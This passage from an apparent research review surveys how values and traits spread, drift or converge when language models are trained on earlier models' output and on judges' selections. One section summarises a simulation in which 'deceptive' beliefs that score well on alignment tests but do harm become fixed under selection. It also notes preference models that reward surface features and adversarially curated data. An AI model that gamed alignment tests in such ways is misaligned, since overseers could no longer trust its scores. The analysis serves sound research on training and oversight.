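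The direction of change in those lineages is more informative. Guo and colleagues tracked 200 English verbs over ten generations, and the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%. It also rose in German, from 48% to 70%, and in Turkish, from 71% to 91%. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Under drift, the share of regular forms should have fallen about as often as it rose. A lower temperature favours common forms, which may explain part of the trend, but that alone would not make a rare verb regular if its usual past tense is irregular. The models were probably applying a general rule to verbs they had seen too rarely to learn the irregular form.

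Rare sentence patterns also lost the most variety. Guo and colleagues measured the variety of 50 grammatical constructions. By generation 10, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its variety and the most common quarter had kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. Drift also removes rare items first, so this pattern fits both accounts.

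The comparison of two starting corpora points more clearly to attraction. The lineage that started from ordinary text and the one that started from artificially regular text began 0.11 apart in their scores for systematic sentence structure, but ended only 0.02 apart. Both scores were still falling, so the experiment does not show where they would have settled.

### Restarting from the base model or continuing from the last one

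Guo and colleagues, and Le in the experiment above, trained every generation from the same base model, so earlier generations could affect a new model only through their text. The prior mean m therefore stays fixed, and every round of training pulls the lineage toward it again.

If a developer instead continues from the previous model's weights, that model's tendencies become the new prior. Suppose a base model expresses a value in 50% of its answers, and its prior counts as much as 1,000 training answers. The developer trains it on 1,000 outside answers, 80% of which express the value, and the resulting model expresses it 65% of the time. That model then writes 1,000 answers to train the next generation. If the developer restarts from the base model each generation, the expected share falls to 57.5%, then to 53.8%, and eventually returns to 50%. If the developer continues from the 65% model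 and its prior still counts as much as 1,000 answers, the expected share stays at 65%, because the prior and the training data both have that share. Only random sampling changes the share, by about 0.75 percentage points per generation, and the share has no tendency to return to its earlier value.

The difference between restarting and continuing with the same weights matters most if training has a small, consistent side effect. Suppose the value starts at 50% and every training run adds one percentage point. With continued weights, it reaches 60% after ten generations. With restarting, it never rises above 52%, because each restart halves the accumulated deviation before training adds another point. Restarting prevents errors from accumulating in the weights, although the text still carries part of every earlier error.

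Le compared restarted and continued training directly and got mixed results. In one test, OPT-125m trained on summaries of AI papers written after its pretraining. Each generation's data was 30% human text and 70% text from the previous model. In the late generations, restarted models gave rare words in human text about 62% of the probability that a lineage trained only on human text gave them. The restarted lineages had levelled off by then, but continued models were at about 44% and still falling by roughly 7% per generation, because continued training was gradually erasing what OPT had learned in pretraining.

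In Le's other test, continuing helped. The human text now said where 2,000 invented people lived, and Le asked each model to complete sentences such as "X lives in". With 30% human text, continued models named the right city for 65% of the people and restarted models for 19%. A lineage that saw only human text reached 55%, less than the continued models, because each generation started without what the previous one had learned. When 40% of the people moved in every generation, the advantage shrank, with continued models right for 28% of the people and restarted models for 12%. Continued models also named a former city more often, for 21% of the people compared with 8%, because their weights preserved facts that were no longer true.

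A developer who corrects an unwanted value in the training data may face the same trade-off. If training continues from the old weights, the model may keep traces of the value. Restarting from the base model removes those traces but also brings back the base model's own tendencies.

### From words and facts to values

None of these retraining experiments measured a value. Le counted words and tested facts, Guo and colleagues studied grammar, and Gilestro's networks generated items and images. Researchers have tracked political slant in other retraining experiments, and that work bears on which values are amplified. Among the rewriting experiments, the GPT-3 summaries and the arguments for and against a policy deal with values most directly, but they show values in texts, not in a model trained on them. Toxicity, certainty and emotional tone are aspects of style, although a developer may also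 want to control them.

The sampling mathematics and the reasoning about restarted and continued weights apply to both words and stances, but we can't assume that stances change at the same speed as words. A corpus may contain a certain word only once, while a stance can appear in hundreds of differently worded answers, or in none if nobody asks about the topic. The number of relevant examples and the weight of the prior will also differ.

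The end points generalize even less. Most developers aim for low toxicity, and regular verbs follow a rule that a model can learn from thousands of other verbs, so we can't use either case to predict where a lineage's views on immigration would settle. Style and stance can also behave differently in the same model. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's results, certainty converged strongly, while the balance between political sides had no consistent direction.

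Le's test of invented facts is the closest to a measurement of values, because it puts a question to a retrained model and records which answer the model favours. But Le made up the people's names so that OPT would have no prior associations with them, whereas a base model has usually been trained on a lot of text about immigration or honesty. A restarted model that fails to learn where an invented person lives can only guess, but one that fails to learn a stance will probably return to the stance it had before.

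## What happens when a judge or filter chooses what is passed on?

When nobody filters a model's output, all of it can reach the next model. More often, developers have a model write several answers to each request, let a judge pick some of them, and train the next model on those. A value can then spread because the judge prefers it, or because it tends to appear in answers the judge prefers for other reasons.

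### One round of a judged loop

*Value Dynamics*, a project report posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, follows values through such loops. The researcher first fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have an unusual value. Some versions favoured risky gambles, which the researcher measured as the share of answers that chose the gamble. Others had learned to write insecure code. The unmodified base model scored their answers to three fixed questions about their coding habits from 0 to 1 for how insecure they were.

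In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two candidates it preferred. The model then trained on those answers, and the researcher measured the model's value again on prompts outside the training set.

Two measurements predict how the judge will shift the value. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the value among the six candidates. *Agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value, so it is 1 if the judge's ranking follows the value perfectly, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the ranking is reversed. Both are averages over all prompts. The predicted difference in average value between the kept answers and the full set of candidates is spread times agreement.

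In this invented round, each of two prompts has three risky and three safe candidates. The scores show how strongly the judge preferred each candidate to the alternative.

| | Scores of risky answers | Scores of safe answers | Agreement | Judge keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 9, 7, 4 | 6, 5, 2 | 0.53 | two risky |
| Prompt 2 | 9, 5, 4 | 8, 3, 1 | 0.36 | one risky, one safe |

Half the candidates are risky, so the spread is 0.5. Average agreement is 0.44, and multiplying the two gives 0.22. Adding that to the initial 50% gives a forecast of 72% risky answers among those kept. The actual figure is three out of four, or 75%. If the model then picks the gamble in 70% of its answers to new prompts, selection added 25 percentage points and transformation subtracted 5, in Price equation terms.

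Animal breeders use almost the same formula, with a third factor for how strict the selection is. We can leave that factor out here because it is close to 1. When scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best two of six raises the average by about 0.95 standard deviations. A judge that kept only the best of 20 would raise it by about 1.87, and the formula without the third factor would then give a result that is much too low.

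The formula also explains why the change slows down. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose the gamble on every prompt, agreement stays at 0.44, and training reproduces the kept share exactly. From 50%, the share of risky answers rises to about 70%, 87%, 97% and then almost 100%. (The first step is 20 points instead of 22 because some random sets of six are lopsided and so have less spread.) By the third round, many sets contain six risky answers, and the judge can't change the share in those sets, whichever two answers it keeps.

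### Forecasting whole runs

The average of the kept answers predicted the model's next value better than assuming no change did. Across 340 rounds, its mean error was 0.081 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. Spread multiplied by agreement accounted for 80% of the variance in how far the judge's picks differed from the candidates.

The advantage over assuming no change was larger for whole runs than for single rounds. Using only measurements from the first round, the researcher predicted the final value with a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The prediction error grew only slightly with distance, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the change came in the first rounds, so assuming no change does badly over a whole run but only moderately badly over an average round.

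To imitate real runs, the researcher added random noise to the measurement of the value from a limited number of answers, to the judge's picks, and to training. Measurement noise affects only the reading, while the other two change the model. Simulated runs then accumulated about as much round-to-round change as real ones (0.709 compared with 0.648) and reversed direction about as often (1.22 and 1.20 times per run). Their final values had a standard deviation of 0.387, compared with 0.370 for real runs. The researcher set the size of the noise from errors in the same data, which partly explains the match. The simulation's 80% ranges contained 89% of the real final values, so they were somewhat too wide.

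These results cover two values in two small models over a few rounds, with one kind of training. But they show that a value can be far more predictable when a judge chooses what is passed on than under drift, where the best forecast is always no change.

### How the training method changes a judge's influence

The models in *Value Dynamics* learned by imitating the kept answers. In preference training, a model also learns from the rejected ones, and the choice of algorithm then matters. Bhatia and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning sets most of a model's stances, compared three algorithms:

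- PPO trains a separate reward model on the judge's choices, then trains the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.
- DPO does without the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, taking the fine-tuned model's probabilities as the reference.
- SimPO drops the reference as well. It compares the two answers' probabilities, adjusted for length, and mostly stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

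Ordinary preference pairs rarely differ in stance, so what *Value Dynamics* calls their spread is close to zero. Bhatia and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled either all the supporting answers or all the opposing ones as preferred.

Training a small Llama model on pairs whose preferred answers supported immigration raised its support by 53 percentage points with DPO and 15 with SimPO, but didn't change it with PPO. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, PPO again changed almost nothing, while DPO moved the model toward opposition without making that its main stance. Bhatia and colleagues explain that DPO's push is strongest when the fine-tuned model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. PPO changed the stances more when its penalty was weaker.

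How the algorithms rank by their effect on values depends on the data, however. On UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, SimPO raised support for immigration by 18 points, PPO by 11 and DPO by 2. Preference training also sometimes changes values that earlier training had set. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* traces OLMo-3 through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and finds that its values changed along the way, including a loss of safety after DPO. The same choices by a judge can therefore have a large effect in one developer's training and almost none in another's.

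### Where a fixed judge leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if the same judge chooses in every generation. The old model writes K candidates, and the judge picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. The next model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly. With very many candidates, the probability of an answer x changes to

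p′(x) = p(x) e^r(x) / E[e^r],

where E is the average over the old model's answers.

Suppose answers that express a value have a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. When a judge chooses between two candidates and only one expresses the value, it picks that one 73% of the time. The value's share then changes from p to p + 0.46p(1 − p) in each generation, which is the equation for direct bias. A share of 2% rises to 2.9% after one generation and about 54% after ten. If the judge chooses among very many candidates instead, the share rises from 2% to 5.3% after one generation and 99.8% after ten.

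Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r, where r is an answer's reward, rises in each generation by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. The rise continues until the variance is zero and only the answers with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to each other. If three stances tie for the top score and start at 10%, 5% and 5%, they end at 50%, 25% and 25%. With finite samples, drift would then change these shares, because the judge scores all three equally.

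In one set of experiments, an image generator was retrained ten times on its own pictures of ten kinds of object. The researchers kept 2,500 of every 50,000 pictures. When the judge rewarded pictures that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, the generator ended up making almost only aeroplanes. In another run, the judge rewarded pictures of any kind that the classifier could identify confidently. The generator still made increasingly unequal numbers of the ten kinds, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A judge can therefore favour a value that it was not designed to select for.

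The theory leaves out sampling error and anything the learner adds, and language models do not always follow it. A judge can favour a trait without making it stronger. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that in most settings, repeated fine-tuning on a model's own output left a trait about as strong as before or weakened it. When the trait grew stronger, the text usually also degenerated into repeated fragments or strings of emoji, and the amplification generally disappeared with a different random seed. Under DPO, it also disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model, as we would expect from the earlier comparison of restarted and continued weights.

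### Judges with and without a standard of their own

Some judges favour only what models already tend to write. In the method that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. With this reward, Ferbach and colleagues' formula squares each answer's probability and then rescales it. A model that gives two one-word answers in a 60/40 ratio goes to 69/31, then 84/16, then 96/4. If it had started at 40/60, the other answer would have taken over, so this judge works like conformist bias.

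Riis drew a similar contrast for the text ecosystems described earlier. The writers here still learn from short stretches of text but can look a few words ahead before choosing the next one. Under *descriptive* publication, they publish whatever they generate. Under *normative* publication, a rule favours text that meets a standard, such as correctness or novelty.

Riis's Theorem 2 describes what the public text can settle into under each kind of publication. With descriptive publication, the text ends up containing only patterns that a writer with a short memory could produce without looking ahead, so looking ahead no longer makes a difference. With normative publication, longer patterns can survive if the standard requires structure that can't be produced with short memory alone. The proof covers rules that favour better text gradually, but not rules with a sharp cut-off.

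In a test with a five-symbol alphabet, Riis measured how far the public text differed from what a short-memory writer would produce. After 40 generations, the text had stopped changing under both descriptive and normative publication. It had kept its longer patterns only under normative publication, where the difference was 2.57 bits out of a possible 4.64. Under descriptive publication, the difference was practically zero.

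A standard can also reduce variety. When Riis filtered the Conan Doyle model's text to avoid word sequences that led to dead ends, the model could keep using its full context for longer, but the text became more repetitive. Riis adds that publishing only finished work can deprive later models of the failed attempts and intermediate steps they need to learn how to debug a program or search for a proof.

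Guo and colleagues tested a filter on real language models over ten generations. One lineage trained on all 50,000 passages from the previous model, one on a random 70% of them, and one on the best 70%. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, chose the best passages by checking whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether their statements were consistent, and whether a summary kept their meaning.

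| | Start | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic sentence structure, no filter | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Systematic sentence structure, random 70% | 0.41 | not given | 0.33 |
| Systematic sentence structure, best 70% | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Regular verb forms, no filter | 62% | 75% | 87% |
| Regular verb forms, best 70% | 62% | not given | 71% |

The random filter, which cut the sample from 50,000 to 35,000 passages, made no detectable difference, so the benefit of the quality filter came from which passages it kept rather than from the smaller sample. The quality filter did not score sentence structure or verb forms directly, but it probably affected them by hitch-hiking, because well-structured passages did better on the three tests.

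Even with the quality filter, the texts came to differ from human writing. Human texts scored about 0.43 for sentence structure, and the filtered lineage ended above that. Verbs still became more regular, but more slowly. Both the filter and the models' own tendencies influenced the texts, and neither measure had clearly settled after ten generations.

### Harmful values that score well

The passages that Guo and colleagues kept were better by the tests they used, but a judge's score does not always reflect what people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people's choices with those of preference models, which developers train to predict human choices and often use as judges. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons designed to isolate surface features such as length. These features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the models' preferences and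 −0.12 with people's.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what such errors do over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has one number for how much it raises the model's score on an alignment test and another for how much good or harm it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief "deceptive" if it raises the score but does harm, although nothing in the simulation intends to deceive anyone.

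The parameter ρ is the correlation between a belief's test score and its true worth, and β sets how strongly test results affect which models have descendants. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its overall score. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another is 1.1 times as likely to be chosen when β = 1, and 4.5 times as likely when β = 15. A descendant inherits all of its parent's beliefs, so a harmful belief can spread if the parent's other beliefs score well.

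In the simplest version, without mutation, the starting share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

which is 25% when the test is uninformative (ρ = 0), 10% when ρ = 0.8 and zero when ρ = 1. Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting. With ρ = 0, deceptive beliefs made up an average of 35% of all beliefs at the end, because selection had removed many low-scoring beliefs and could not tell the harmful high-scoring ones from the rest. With ρ = 1, none remained. The models' test scores were almost the same across the whole range of ρ, so the scores would not have revealed the difference.

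Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% from the weakest to the strongest setting of β, the strength of selection. A developer who relied more heavily on the same test would reach much the same result faster.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups: beneficial ones that score well, nearly neutral ones with low scores, and harmful ones that score as well as the beneficial ones. Deceptive beliefs made up 32% at the end when the harmful group supplied 10% of the beliefs, and 55% when it supplied 50%. The increase from 10% to 32% somewhat overstates the growth, because the groups overlap and a few beliefs from the other two also score well but do harm.

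Mutation swapped some inherited beliefs for random new ones, which gave selection fresh variety. With β = 15, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the models did no more good. In a later set of simulations, Eicher changed the test as well:

| Change | Test score | True worth | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs | no clear change | −0.060 | not given |
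| Test gradually becomes a better guide to worth | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −4.4 points |
| Both of these, with mutation | no clear change | +0.122 | −8.7 points |

Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so we can't tell whether the last result needed all three. The percentages also depend on invented distributions of beliefs and are not estimates for real models. More generally, the simulation shows that a harmful value can become fixed even if the judge doesn't prefer harm, as long as that value scores as well as the good ones.

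### Exhausted, stable and moving end points

A value may stop changing under a judge because the candidate answers have become too alike for the judge's choices to move it. This happened in one *Value Dynamics* experiment, although the judge still had a preference. Adding answers from the base model restored the variety, and the value began to move again in the direction the judge favoured. Ferbach and colleagues' theory predicts that any loop with one fixed judge and no outside data will get stuck in this way, but the value stays stuck only while nothing new enters the loop.

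A stable end point needs a source that keeps replacing what the judge removes, and human text can be that source. Suppose a value appears in 20% of human answers, and half of each generation's training data is human. The other half is chosen from the previous model's answers by Ferbach and colleagues' judge, which gives the value a reward of 1 and picks from very many candidates. The value's share then settles at about 44% whether it starts at 1% or 99%, so removing some of the value or adding more of it has only a temporary effect.

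In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) found intermediate outcomes of this kind with an image generator and a judge that preferred aeroplanes. Each of the ten kinds of object made up 10% of the real pictures. After 20 rounds with half the training pictures real, four kinds that the judge did not prefer had shares of 6% to 8%. With 80% real pictures, their shares were about 10% to 11%. Real data may not be enough to offset the selection if someone chooses the synthetic examples to do damage. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not protect the generator from a hostile curator.

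Several judges can also preserve variety, but only if they choose separately. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) modelled a company that picks what its model learns from and a public that then picks which outputs to share. If both like some of the same outputs best, only those survive. If they have no favourites in common, only the company's favourites survive, and the public's preferences decide among them. The researchers also proved that no such process can simultaneously preserve both sides' favourites, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every starting point.

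The same group found a partial solution in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), where a random draw decides which of two judges makes each choice. Suppose judge A makes 60% of the choices and always finds an answer it likes among the candidates. Then about 60% of the training data will suit judge A, even if such answers had become rare in the model's output. Falahati and colleagues proved that if the judges' tastes differ enough, both kinds of answer survive in shares close to how often each judge chooses. If each judge still gives the other's favourites up to a tenth of the weight it gives its own, the 60% share can end up anywhere between 56% and 67%. Averaging the two judges' scores would not have this effect, because it would create a single judge again.

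Changing the judge can change where a value ends up. After the value in one *Value Dynamics* run had risen almost to the top of the risk scale, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer, and the value fell. When two answers have nearly equal rewards, even a small change in the judge is enough. A fixed judge eventually takes the answer with the slightly higher reward to 100%, but if a small change makes that answer's reward the lower one, its share goes to zero. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that loops that use only synthetic data are unstable in this way, and that tying each new model to a reference makes them stable.

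Models can also change the preferences of their judges. In Wei and colleagues' theory, people come to prefer what the model shows them. Without real data, any output with a large enough initial advantage can displace all others, and people's preferences then settle on it. In their experiments, a generator whose judge initially preferred aeroplanes went from 10% aeroplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds, and one whose judge preferred cats shifted similarly toward cats. When 90% of the training pictures were real, both stayed close to an even mix.

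Those runs are a weak test of changing preferences, because the judge moved only 1% of the way toward the generator's output in each round. The mathematical guarantee of a single end point also requires much stricter conditions than the experiments suggest are needed. For the judge used in the experiments, it would apply only if less than one ten-billionth of the training data were synthetic. Even for a judge with almost no preference, it requires more than five-sixths of the data to be real. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these limits are worst cases, so the evidence that 10% synthetic data is safe comes from the experiments, not the proof.

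Even a judge that never changes can start to push a value the other way, because agreement depends on the candidates as well as the judge. A judge that rewards careful reasoning will favour risk if the risky answers happen to be better argued, and caution if training later improves the arguments for the safe choice. In one set of *Value Dynamics* runs that differed only in their random seed, agreement changed so much over time that the value rose in some runs and fell in others. The first-round forecast could not predict this because it assumes that agreement stays the same.

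## Which picture predicts that models will come to share the same values?

Each of the *Value Dynamics* runs that diverged by seed is in effect a short lineage. Drift and attraction usually both make answers less varied within a lineage, but they predict different amounts of variety between lineages. That variety determines whether someone who consults models from several companies gets several opinions or one.

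### Ten lineages that start at 30%

Suppose ten developers each start a lineage with a model that expresses a certain value in 30% of its answers, and none of them uses another's data. Under drift, each lineage has a 30% chance of ending with the value in every answer and a 70% chance of losing it. On average, three lineages end at 100% and seven at zero. The variance between lineages starts at zero and approaches 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

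If the ten developers' models instead share an attractor at 80%, all ten lineages end up near 80%, with some scatter from sampling. The table compares the two cases for lineages that learn from 100 independent answers per generation. In the attractor case, the attraction closes 10% of the remaining gap to 80% each generation.

| | Drift | Attraction toward 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average share after 10 generations | 30% | 63% |
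| Standard deviation between lineages after 10 generations | 14 points | 9 points |
| Average share in the long run | 30% | 80% |
| Standard deviation between lineages in the long run | 46 points | 8 points |
| Chance that two answers from one lineage differ (42% at the start) | 0% | 31% |
| Chance that two answers from different lineages differ (42% at the start) | 42% | 32% |

Neutral drift reduces variety within each lineage of models and increases it between lineages. A model asked the same question twice eventually gives the same answer both times, but two models from different lineages still disagree as often as they did at the start. Under attraction, answers from two models differ little more often than two answers from the same model.

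Both pictures have exceptions. An attractor at 50% would make each lineage's answers more varied, raising the chance that two of them differ from 42% to about 48%. Drift can make separate lineages agree about a rare value. All ten lineages end up agreeing only about 3% of the time if the value starts at 30%, but there is an 82% chance that all ten lose it if it starts at 2%.

Isolated lineages can also come to agree because the same judge selects their training data. Agreement between them is therefore evidence of a common influence, which could come from the learners or from whoever chooses their data.

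### More than one attractor

A shared pull does not guarantee agreement, because there may be several attractors. Suppose one is at 10% and another at 80%, with a boundary at 50%, and chance is too weak to carry a lineage across it. Ten lineages that start at 30% all go to 10%. If six start at 30% and four at 60%, the six go to 10% and the four to 80%, even though every model has the same tendencies.

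The final split could easily be mistaken for drift. But if the developers repeated the process from the same starting points, the same six lineages would end up low each time, whereas under drift the set would change.

If there are several attractors, what models have in common at the start matters as much as what pulls on them later. Models from different developers will tend to start on the same side of a boundary between attractors if they are built on the same base model or similar web text.

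### Shared data and migration

The lineages described so far were isolated, but real ones are not. Developers train on overlapping web text and on each other's outputs, so chance changes in one lineage spread to others. Suppose all ten developers fine-tune on the same 100 answers, drawn from models that express the value 30% of the time. By chance, 36 of the 100 answers express it. All ten new models then move to 36%, although nothing favoured the value. If the developers keep sharing one sample per generation, all ten lineages eventually reach either 100% or 0% together, with zero variance between them throughout.

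Much less sharing is enough to stop lineages from drifting apart. Population geneticists study this with Sewall Wright's island model, in which many separate populations each receive a few migrants per generation from a common pool. Gilestro derives the same formula for an AI model that learns from its predecessor's answers plus m fresh samples from an unchanging source. When m is small compared with the rest of the training data, the lineage loses only a fraction 1/(2m + 1) of the source's variety. In the island model, the variance between populations reaches that same fraction of its value under complete isolation.

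For the value at 30%, the variance between lineages therefore settles at about 0.21/(2m + 1).

| Answers from the common pool per generation | Variance compared with isolation | Standard deviation between lineages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 46 points |
| 1 | 33% | 26 points |
| 10 | 5% | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.5% | 3 points |

How close the lineages stay depends on the number of outside answers each one uses, regardless of how many of its own it uses. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation keeps populations from separating too far. The same few migrants make up a smaller share of a larger population, but they can still keep it close to the others because it drifts more slowly.

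Removing an existing difference takes much more exchange than preventing one. If ten of a lineage's 10,000 training answers come from the common pool, its distance from the average shrinks by 0.1% per generation, and halving it takes about 690 generations. If 10% of the answers come from the pool, halving it takes about seven. Over the few generations that matter for AI, a small amount of shared data can therefore keep similar models from diverging, but it can't make different models alike.

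If the common pool contains only the ten lineages' own output, the pool drifts too. In the very long run, the lineages then behave like one large population, with a 30% chance that the value spreads to all of them and a 70% chance that it disappears. Drift with exchange therefore predicts agreement, as attraction does, but under drift chance determines which value the models agree on.

### How similar are the answers of different models?

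The best-known evidence that models from different developers resemble each other comes from their answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 such requests from WildChat and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered every request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum.

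For the 25 models that the researchers describe in detail, several answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.81 to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 to those of a Qwen model. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from an average of about eight models.

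These scores are weaker evidence of shared ideas than they seem, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests as a reference, and these had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs expressing different ideas in reply to one request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of them exceeding 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they are still more similar than this baseline, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

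The count of eight models is also hard to interpret, because nobody has calculated what it would be for 25 independent writers answering the same request. The count would be 1 if each model's answers resembled only its own, and about 22 if the 25 models were indistinguishable.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and had a language model label the ideas in the answers directly. A river was the metaphor in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models and 90.2% of answers from older models. This agreement is strong, but the models may simply be reproducing a human habit, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The agreement also depends on the request. Across 12 topics, prompts that asked for something less obvious cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The models could still produce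 rarer ideas, which would have disappeared after fixation.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, made the missing comparison with humans, but on a different task. They gave 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, which asked for such things as unusual uses for a fork or ten unrelated words. The models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did, even when the researchers kept only one model from each of seven developers. Telling the models to be more creative increased the variety slightly, but people's answers still varied more.

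How much agreement between models counts as excessive depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when analysts change their definition of independence or their choice of models and questions. The same caution applies to comparisons of models' values.

### Comparing values across developers

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest agreement between models. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each option represented one of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence or self-direction. Five American and five Chinese models answered, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 or 1.00 for every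 pair of models. For pairs among 47 American participants, correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

This contrast exaggerates how unusual the models are. Each person answered only about 110 questions, while most of the models answered 75,000. With 110 answers, chance alone would shift a value that someone chooses 10% of the time by about 3 percentage points. When Huang and colleagues averaged the 47 people's profiles, the result had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average. Each model's profile resembles the average of many people, and the averages of two large groups of people would probably also agree closely. Because the profiles are totals, two models can have the same profile and still give different advice in many individual cases.

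Other comparisons place models away from the human average. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, whom they sorted into five types. Of the 12 leading models in their main table, nine were closest to the same type, which values excitement, power and independence and accounts for only 10.5% of people. Smaller open models were more scattered.

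The leading models' clustering at one moment doesn't show that they converged on a "fixed attractor", as the researchers describe it. Six of the nine models in the cluster belong to one family, OpenAI's. Successive releases in the same family also had different profiles, which doesn't suggest a fixed end point. Fine-tuning narrowed the range of a model's answers, but the direction in which it shifted them depended on the developer. Qwen models moved almost straight toward the human average, while early Llama models moved in a very different direction. If these are attractors, they may belong to particular training methods rather than to language models in general.

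*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides some evidence that models' preferences become more similar as the models become more capable. It asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, including policy proposals, and estimated how much each model favoured each outcome. Most models' political preferences also lay close together. The researchers suggest overlapping pretraining data as the cause, but measurement error may also contribute. The study also found that weaker models choose less consistently, and inconsistent choices make any two models look less alike, even if their underlying leanings match.

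In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six developers to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying an answer sheet, and compared their ratings with those of an American sample. Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings. But for almost every developer, larger and more capable models differed more from the human ratings, and in the same direction. They judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely, and breaches of loyalty and authority less severely.

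A value can grow stronger in every lineage without the lineages becoming more alike, so Kirgis's evidence supports a common push on moral judgments but doesn't show that the developers' models are converging.

Models differ most when a request forces them to choose between two good principles. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 such requests and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. One asked for a punchy board presentation that guaranteed savings and left out all caveats. A model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each principle. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000.

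The developers' models also had recognisable priorities. Claude models more often put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The pattern was more mixed on business effectiveness and social equity. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the totals don't indicate how often models disagree in ordinary use. The totals are compatible with Huang and colleagues' near-perfect correlations, because models can rank broad values alike and still resolve hard cases differently.

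### Runs that differ only in their random seed

If attraction were strong enough, training the same model twice would produce the same values. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) tested something close to this, but for language rather than values. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. The title uses "drift" broadly to mean any movement away from ordinary human language.

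Sullivan and Koller trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school math problems, with five random seeds for each model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on worked solutions, also with five seeds. They then cut off each model's written reasoning at various points and asked the other four runs of the same kind to guess its final answer without seeing the problem.

The Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following each other's reasoning than the fine-tuned runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had developed its own way of writing. The result was the reverse for Qwen. It could already solve many of the problems, so it mostly had to learn to stop after giving an answer, while Llama and Gemma had to find new methods.

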